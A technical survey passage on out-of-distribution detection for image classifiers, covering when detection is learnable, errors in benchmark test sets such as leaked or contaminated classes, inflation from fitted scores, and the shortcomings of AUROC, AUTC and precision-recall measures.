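Every detector depends on some assumption about p_out, the distribution of unseen inputs, because p_out is unknown. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that without such an assumption, no method can guarantee better performance than chance. For example, the unseen inputs might all fall where a fixed score is highest, and the detector would then accept them as known.

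Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask which assumptions are enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more known examples, approaches the lowest error that its family of detectors can achieve. It must do so for every combination of known and unseen distributions under consideration. If α is the share of unseen inputs, the error is

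R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the error on known inputs, including wrong labels, and R_out is the share of unseen inputs that the detector accepts. A necessary condition is that for every α, the lowest possible R_α equals (1 − α) times the lowest R_in plus α times the lowest R_out. Roughly, a single detector must be able to do as well as possible on known and unseen inputs at the same time.

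This condition usually fails when the two distributions overlap. In the example where known inputs follow N(0, 1) and unseen inputs follow N(2, 1), accepting everything gives R_in = 0 if there is only one known class, and rejecting everything gives R_out = 0, but no detector achieves both. With α = 0.5, the best rule accepts x below 1 and misclassifies 16% of inputs.

Detection is difficult partly because α is unknown. With α = 0.1, the best cutoff in this example moves from 1 to 2.1, and an algorithm that sees only known inputs cannot tell which cutoff to use. The ratio score still has an AUROC of 0.921, so detection can be useful even when the problem is "not learnable". *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also gives a necessary condition for learnability under AUROC. Measuring by AUROC removes the need to choose a cutoff, but the algorithm still needs to know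 where unseen inputs lie.

Even when the known and unseen distributions do not overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks and common output-based scores, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, a large enough network can then learn which inputs are known by learning each one separately. Digital images meet this requirement, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so the guarantee has no practical value by itself.

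Fang and colleagues also show when detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible known distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, one detector can be nearly optimal on known inputs and on every unseen distribution that might accompany it. A nearest-neighbour detector can succeed if the inputs are bounded, a gap of at least τ separates known inputs from unseen ones, and the known classes are themselves learnable. Fang and colleagues describe this as the far-OOD case and leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open problem.

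In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every allowed distribution, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm always succeeds with enough examples but may need far more for some distributions than for others. They consider only the decision to accept or reject, and they assume that the share of unseen inputs is known.

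| What is known about the distributions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ separates them | Yes | If the known region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one has a smooth density | Yes | If the known region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the known region is convex | No | No |
| The same, and the known distribution has a density | Yes | No |

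"No" means that the assumption does not guarantee success in every case. The "No" for convex regions applies in two or more dimensions. The values of τ, the smoothness and the size limit must also be known in advance.

The counterexample in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists and the family of detectors is simple enough. Each detector in the counterexample accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and no finite sample of known inputs is enough to determine which number to leave out.

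If a gap of τ separates known and unseen inputs, the algorithm accepts any input within τ of a training example, because no unseen input can be that close. The third row matters more for near-OOD detection because it requires no gap. If the density of unseen inputs is smooth and falls to zero at the edge of the known region, few unseen inputs can lie very close to a known one, so accepting inputs in small balls around the training examples causes few mistakes.

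These guarantees may still require an unrealistic amount of data. Suppose the known region is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 10τ. Covering it takes at least 5^d balls of radius τ, or almost 10 million when d = 10. Real features may occupy far fewer dimensions than the network's feature space has, which would reduce the number. But a gap between images does not guarantee a gap between features. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks mapped dogs and cats to nearly the same place, even though their pixels differ.

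### Is the task misspecified?

Li and colleagues are right that if a classifier's features are already fixed and do not distinguish dogs from cats, no post-hoc detector can distinguish them either. Their stronger claim, that the whole approach is flawed, depends on how often inputs from unseen classes produce features similar to those of known classes.

This confusion may be uncommon for far-OOD inputs. In OpenOOD v1.5, the best post-hoc detector for ImageNet-1K had a far-OOD AUROC of 0.957, and on Waterbirds the Mahalanobis detector accepted fewer than 1% of unrelated images. Having unusual features is not the same as belonging to a new class, but in these tests the two mostly coincide. A designer who expects only far-OOD inputs can reasonably use a detector of this kind. But it can easily fail when unseen images share something with the training data, as land and water scenes without the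 known birds do.

A second reply is that broader training helps. Li and colleagues write that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection, but they maintain that it does not remove the underlying mismatch. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 additional classes supports the same conclusion. One network may therefore be able to avoid error that is irreducible for another.

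A detector that uses unmodified, pretrained DINOv2 features rejects images from other domains well but accepts most images of unseen classes from the same domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore propose using two sets of features. A DINOv2 filter first rejects images from other domains, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images, and a detector trained on the known classes then checks the rest. The filter addresses the loss of domain information, but the second detector can still confuse similar classes.

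Li and colleagues recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The result of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath applies to such methods too, so they would also need some assumption about p_out. The lack of information about p_out is therefore a problem for any general-purpose detector, whether or not it is built from a classifier.

For the same reason, the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle overstates how much a better detector could gain. The oracle is trained on the dataset it must reject, while a deployed detector must handle many kinds of unseen input at once. A fairer oracle would be trained on several OOD datasets and tested on a different one. Li and colleagues' transfer experiment suggests it would do considerably worse, since the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist harder to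 detect.

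## Errors that benchmarks introduce

Some "unseen" test sets contain images of known classes. If dogs are a known class, for example, a detector that accepts a photograph of a dog is right, but the benchmark counts an error. Such miscounts account for some of the confusion between known and unseen classes in published results. Other benchmark errors make a detector look better than it is.

### Known objects in "unseen" images

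Many test sets for ImageNet classifiers come from other image collections, where a label may name only one thing in the picture. A photograph labelled "kitchen" may also show a toaster, which is an ImageNet class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein) examined the commonly used sets and found severe problems in most of them, including sets from open-set recognition. In some cases, more than half of the images in a set contained objects from known classes.

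Suppose half of the images in a test set meant to contain only unseen classes show known classes, and a perfect detector scores them like any other known image. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the detector also accepts 95% of this half, so its measured FPR95 is 47.5% instead of 0, and its AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1.

Images of known classes wrongly included in the unseen test set can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose these images make up half of the test set. Detector A accepts 10% of the truly unseen images and 95% of the wrongly included ones. Detector B accepts 25% and 60%, perhaps because the known objects in the wrongly included images are small or partly hidden. A is better at both rejecting unseen classes and accepting known ones, but B ranks higher because its measured FPR95 is 42.5%, compared with 52.5% for A.

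Some of the overlap between unseen and known classes comes from class names. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) points out that ImageNet-O, a set of images that classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence, includes "pastry dough" as an unseen class although "dough" is a known one. In another set, "basin" is unseen and "lakeside" is known, but many pictures of the two look the same.

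Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein propose NINCO as a replacement. Liang and colleagues describe it as a reliable benchmark. They report that it covers 64 classes and that its creators inspected each image to confirm that it contains no object from a known class. Checking by hand keeps such a set small. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky warn that sets like NINCO can still differ from ImageNet in how the images look, because their creators did not follow ImageNet's collection process. A detector could then reject an image for its appearance instead of its class.

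### Unseen classes in ImageNet's own style

ImageNet-OOD is an attempt to test semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built it in five steps:

1. Start from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied the 1,000 known classes, so that known and unseen images come from the same collection process.
2. Remove the known classes and every broader or narrower class. "Frozen dessert" has to go because it includes ice cream, a known class.
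3. Remove all organisms, because ImageNet's class hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy does not connect the two.
4. Replace each known class with the broadest category that still separates it from the other known classes, and remove everything in those categories. A classifier for dogs and vehicles may really have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case a cat is not clearly new.
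5. Inspect the remaining classes by hand and drop those that people cannot reliably tell from known ones, such as viola and violin.

The manual selection took 20 hours, and a final review of the images took another six. The result has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The following table compares the average AUROCs of six of the detectors with those on OpenImage-O, an older, hand-picked set of images from outside ImageNet.

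| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 |

ASH ranked first of the nine methods on OpenImage-O and sixth on ImageNet-OOD. Its margin over the softmax score fell from 0.055 to −0.003, ViM's from 0.043 to zero, and the maximum logit's from 0.033 to 0.007. The maximum logit's remaining gain came from giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had mislabelled. It ranked the unseen images almost identically to the softmax score.

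The two test sets differ in more than covariate shift, so the table alone doesn't show why the gains disappeared. ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, and its classes may be harder. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of known classes. They used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its closest ImageNet-1K image. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more readily than the unseen classes.

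Zooming in on a single photograph was enough to lower its ranking under several detection methods. A ResNet-50 correctly identified an ostrich, and the softmax score, energy score, ViM and ReAct all ranked the picture above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. When the picture was zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still 98% confident, and the softmax score still ranked it above 95.3% of those images. The energy score now ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

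Another test used the detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so a detector should do no better or worse than chance. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROCs were close to 0.5, as expected. But the detectors tended to reject blurred photographs of known classes and accept noisy ones, so simple properties of an image can change the score even when the network has learned nothing.

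A similar control exposed a problem in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in a reinforcement-learning agent's environment. The anomalies begin partway through a run, and every later moment is labeled anomalous. When the same labels were applied to undisturbed runs of a simulated spacecraft landing, one detector had an AUROC of 0.812 because its score drifted over time. The benchmark's main measure therefore compares normal and disturbed runs at the same moment, and on that measure the detector's overall AUROC is 0.539.

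### An "unseen" class that was in the training data

Test sets can also go wrong when a designer splits the classes of one dataset into known and unseen. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran describes a test on scanned documents with memos as the unseen class. One detector switched off parts of the network at random, recorded 77 measurements of how the network's features responded, and computed a Mahalanobis distance from them. Its AUROC was 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.634. But an oracle that learned from labelled examples separated the memos from the known documents perfectly in all five runs.

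The network had learned memos as one of its classes, and the detector's model of known documents included them. Accepting memos was therefore correct.

An AUROC of 0.326 is compatible with this explanation, because known classes mislabelled as unseen score 0.5 only on average. If each of K equally large known classes is labelled "unseen" in turn and the detector stays the same, the K AUROCs average exactly 0.5. This is because each pair of inputs from different classes is compared twice, once with each input labelled unseen, and the detector ranks the pair correctly only once. A class with typical features scores below 0.5 and one with unusual features scores above it. When Balachandran deliberately made the same mistake with five CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 ranged from 0.251 for automobiles to 0.729 for cats.

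Deleting the memos and retraining the network raised the original detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. AUROC was between 0.818 and 0.891 for three other document types, each left out of training in the same way. After the correction, there was also no reason to prefer the elaborate detector, since ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937 on the memos.

### A test for leaked classes

Balachandran proposes a test for such leaks that needs no retraining. It flags an unseen class if both of these conditions hold:

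- the oracle's AUROC is at least 0.95, and
- the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC below 0.65.

If a supposedly unseen class has leaked into the training data, an ordinary detector treats it as known, but an oracle should recognise it almost perfectly because the network has learned to separate its training classes. A difficult class that is really unseen should be harder for the oracle too. For example, a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware scored at most 0.60 with ordinary detectors and 0.882 with the oracle.

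To validate the test, Balachandran used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

| "Unseen" class | Settings | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, included in the detector's fit | 20 | 18 |
| The same known class, removed from the detector's fit | 20 | 0 |
| Images from another dataset | 12 | 1 |

The test had a sensitivity of 90% (18 of 20 leaks) and a specificity of 97% (31 of 32 clean settings). The 95% intervals are 70–97% and 84–99%, but even these are weak evidence about other models because all 52 settings share four networks. Both missed leaks involved cats. The one false alarm occurred for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unseen set, a difficult pair with no leak.

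The test gave a borderline result on the one accidental leak. It flagged the memos in only two of five runs when it used the network's ordinary features. It caught them clearly only when it used the 77 measurements, but with measurements of that kind it also wrongly flagged three of five clean CIFAR-10 classes.

Refitting the detector without the suspect class gives a stronger check. In the 20 matched pairs, the best detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the leak and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. Refitting identifies the leak but doesn't repair the benchmark, because the network has still learned features for the class. A fair test has to remove the class from the network's training as well. For the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, removing a class from the detector alone gave AUROCs of at least 0.990, while the truly unseen classes of CIFAR-100 gave 0.926.

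Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no leaks, only the same false alarm. This is reassuring about leaks, but the test can miss known objects in test images. For example, STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images show known classes. The test did not flag STL-10 when it was used as an unseen set for CIFAR-10, where the two networks had AUROCs of 0.803 and 0.767.

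Balachandran also retracted an earlier claim that the oracle's advantage over ordinary detectors grows as unseen inputs get closer to known ones. The correlation was −0.79, but distance was measured using a detector's AUROC. With an independent measure of distance, the correlation was −0.035. Using OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet risks the same circular reasoning, because those groups reflect detectors' results.

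### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

A detector fitted with example OOD images can learn what one dataset looks like instead of how to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Testing it on other images from that dataset rules out memorisation of individual pictures, but the detector can still do well by recognising the dataset. The oracles in the previous section had the same advantage.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measure the advantage by holding out whole datasets. They fit a score in two ways and test both versions on the same half of an OOD dataset. The first version learns from known images and the other half of that dataset. The second learns from the benchmark's other OOD datasets. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC between the two versions the inflation.

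The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The 13 summary scores include the energy score and the distance to the nearest class.

| What they fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant | 0.8991 | 0.8939 | 0.8228 | 0.8075 |
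| Weights for 13 summary scores | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| Weights for all features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

A linear fit on all the features is a real improvement over VarRatio on ImageNet, but about three quarters of the gain that makes it appear to nearly solve the benchmark disappears on a held-out dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fit does worse than VarRatio, which uses no OOD images.

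The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the same fit has an FPR95 of 5.0% on the dataset used to fit it and 35.3% on a held-out one. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 26.2% and 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

### Why fitted scores fail on other datasets

Lee and Kang attribute most of the inflation to information about which known classes an image resembles. If the classifier happens to place house numbers near the class "keyboard", a fitted score can end up rejecting everything near that class. This helps it reject house numbers but not surface textures.

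One experiment compared two versions of a score fitted to an image's distances from all the class means. The first version kept the distances in class order, and the second sorted them by size, which hides the class that each distance belongs to. The inflation was 0.083 on ImageNet and 0.168 on CIFAR-100 with the distances in class order, and 0.031 and 0.068 after sorting. It was larger with class order on all 17 networks.

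The number of parameters mattered much less. Replacing the linear fit on the 13 summary scores with networks of up to about 540,000 parameters raised the inflation on ImageNet from 0.019 to 0.036 and lowered the held-out AUROC from 0.902 to 0.898.

For a linear score, geometry explains the loss. Let Δ_t be the difference between the mean of OOD dataset t and the mean of the known images, after rescaling the features so that each direction has a variance of 1. A fit on dataset t points along Δ_t and separates the two means by the full length ‖Δ_t‖. A fit on the other datasets points along their average difference, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t, and separates them by only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. The loss is therefore

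‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t).

If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, a separation of s gives an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For a length of 3, an angle of 60° reduces the separation from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.856.

Lee and Kang predicted the loss this way for 274 combinations of network and input, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the losses they measured. The average cosine was 0.42 for inputs that reveal the class and 0.91 for those that do not. A designer with several OOD datasets can use the formula to predict which fits will transfer badly.

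Fitting on more OOD datasets reduced the inflation but did not eliminate it. With the ordered distances on ImageNet, the inflation fell from 0.137 when the fit used one other dataset to 0.083 when it used four. This agrees with the results for outlier exposure, which worked best when the training outliers were close to the test outliers.

### VarRatio and the tuning of a single constant

To measure how much a fit gains, Lee and Kang needed a good score with nothing to tune. VarRatio uses the same distances d_c as Mahalanobis++ and the same two quantities as MahaVar, but takes their ratio instead of a weighted sum. With the sign reversed so that higher means "known", it is

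S(x) = log Var_c[d_c(x)] − log min_c d_c(x).

A known image with distances of 2, 20, 20 and 20 has a variance of 60.75 and scores log(60.75/2), or 3.41. An unseen image with distances of 2, 8, 8 and 8 scores 1.22. If all the distances double, the variance quadruples and every score rises by log 2, so the ranking stays the same.

Doubling the distances makes MahaVar's variance term count twice as much relative to the nearest distance, so the method's constant α has to suit the network. The best values were 0.0761 and 0.0073 for two ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, so a published α may not suit another network, even one with the same architecture.

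VarRatio is a strong reference on average, with a mean AUROC of 0.891 on ImageNet, compared with 0.873 for Mahalanobis++, and 0.807 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.793. But on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, it scored 0.765, below the softmax score's 0.781.

Researchers often tune one constant on a validation dataset and then use it on every test set. When Lee and Kang tuned MahaVar's α this way, the inflation was −0.0002 on ImageNet and 0.0001 on CIFAR-100. α only changes the balance between the nearest distance and the variance, so it cannot encode which classes an OOD dataset lies near. It can still adapt slightly to a dataset, and tuning it separately on each test dataset gave an inflation of 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100.

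The near-zero result is partly due to the design of the comparison. The validation sets, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are also test sets, but for every other test set, both versions of α were chosen using datasets other than the one being tested. The result mainly shows that choosing α on one validation dataset worked as well as choosing it on the remaining test sets together. This supports Kim and Yoon's use of OpenImage-O to tune MahaVar, but not ODIN's original tuning on each test dataset.

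The tuning also gained little. The tuned score averaged 0.8940 on ImageNet and 0.8074 on CIFAR-100, against 0.8913 and 0.8084 for VarRatio.

### What AUROC hides about the threshold

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector has to use one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that many benchmarks treat each unseen dataset as a separate problem and may give each its own threshold. A real system cannot do this, because it doesn't know which kind of unseen input will come next. OpenOOD v1.5's version of FPR95 has this flaw, but the version used here avoids it by setting the threshold from known images.

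One example compares ODIN with SNGP, a network that is designed to preserve distances between inputs and has an approximate Gaussian process as its final layer. The known classes are those of CIFAR-10.

| Unseen images | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, FPR95 | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

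At the threshold that rejects 5% of known images, ODIN accepts half of the house numbers in SVHN, even though its AUROC of 0.899 sounds respectable. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried the threshold at which ODIN was as likely to accept an unseen image as to reject a known one, using CIFAR-100 as the unseen set. ODIN then accepted only 17.0% of SVHN, but it rejected 19.6% of known images.

They propose an additional measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. At each threshold, one finds the share of known inputs rejected and the share of unseen inputs accepted, and AUTC is the average of the two shares over all thresholds. Lower is better. The integrals simplify to

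AUTC = ½ (1 − (average score of known inputs − average score of unseen inputs)),

so the measure rewards detectors that keep the two averages far apart. The intended benefit is that small changes in the threshold should then matter less.

AUTC also ignores how much the scores of known and unseen inputs overlap. If every known input scores 0.51 and every unseen one 0.49, the detector separates them perfectly, but its AUTC is 0.49, barely better than the 0.5 of random scores. Suppose another detector gives 90% of known inputs a score of 0.9, the other 10% a score of 0, and every unseen input 0.1. Its AUTC is lower, at 0.145, even though it has to accept every unseen input to accept 95% of known ones.

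Stretching the first detector's scores to 0 and 1 would lower its AUTC to zero without changing any decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC depends on such transformations and weights both kinds of error equally. Scores without fixed limits, such as the energy score and Mahalanobis distance, must be rescaled before AUTC is computed, and the choice of scale affects the result. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, adds that AUTC ignores whether the classifier labels known inputs correctly.

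The other, easier recommendation is to choose one threshold using known images or a separate validation set, and to report both error rates at that threshold for every unseen dataset. This needs no new measure, but the results describe only that threshold, so a user who weighs the two errors differently needs the full curve.

### Rare unseen inputs

AUROC does not depend on how common unseen inputs are, so *What Information Matters?* (2026), a study of OOD detection in graphs, recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) when unseen inputs are rare.

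The mix of known and unseen inputs in a test set may differ greatly from the mix in use. A detector with random scores has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) about equal to the share of positive inputs. If unseen images count as positive, that share is 52% when OpenOOD's 45,000 known ImageNet images are combined with SSB-hard, but 12% when they are combined with NINCO. The AUPRs on the two sets are therefore not comparable.

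The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the proportion of unseen inputs in the test set and on whether known or unseen inputs count as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, computes the area both ways and reports the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. This makes a weak result harder to hide, but the mean still depends on the proportion of unseen inputs.

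A user who can estimate the share π of unseen inputs can calculate the relevant figure directly. If F is the FPR95, the share of rejected inputs that really are unseen is

π(1 − F) / (π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)).

If the FPR95 is 60% and one input in a hundred comes from an unseen class, only about 7% of rejections are correct. But the share of inputs from unseen classes is often unknown and may change.

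### Averages over unseen datasets

An average can hide a failure on one kind of unseen input, as ODIN's three results show. The average also depends on how the data are weighted. SSB-hard supplies 55.6% of all the OOD images in the ImageNet benchmark, so pooling the images would mostly measure performance on SSB-hard. NINCO's evaluation computes its measures for each unseen class and averages the results. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, from a software library for OOD detection, warns that pooling the images gives slightly different figures.

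Reporting the worst result alongside the average can reveal failures that the average hides, though the worst result depends heavily on which datasets or networks are included. Lee and Kang report both across 11 ImageNet classifiers, where the energy score's AUROC ranged from 0.525 on the worst to 0.904 on the best. They also found that averaging within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups first, instead of weighting all six CIFAR-100 test sets equally, changes AUROCs by more than 0.01, which is about as much as MahaVar gained over Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-100.
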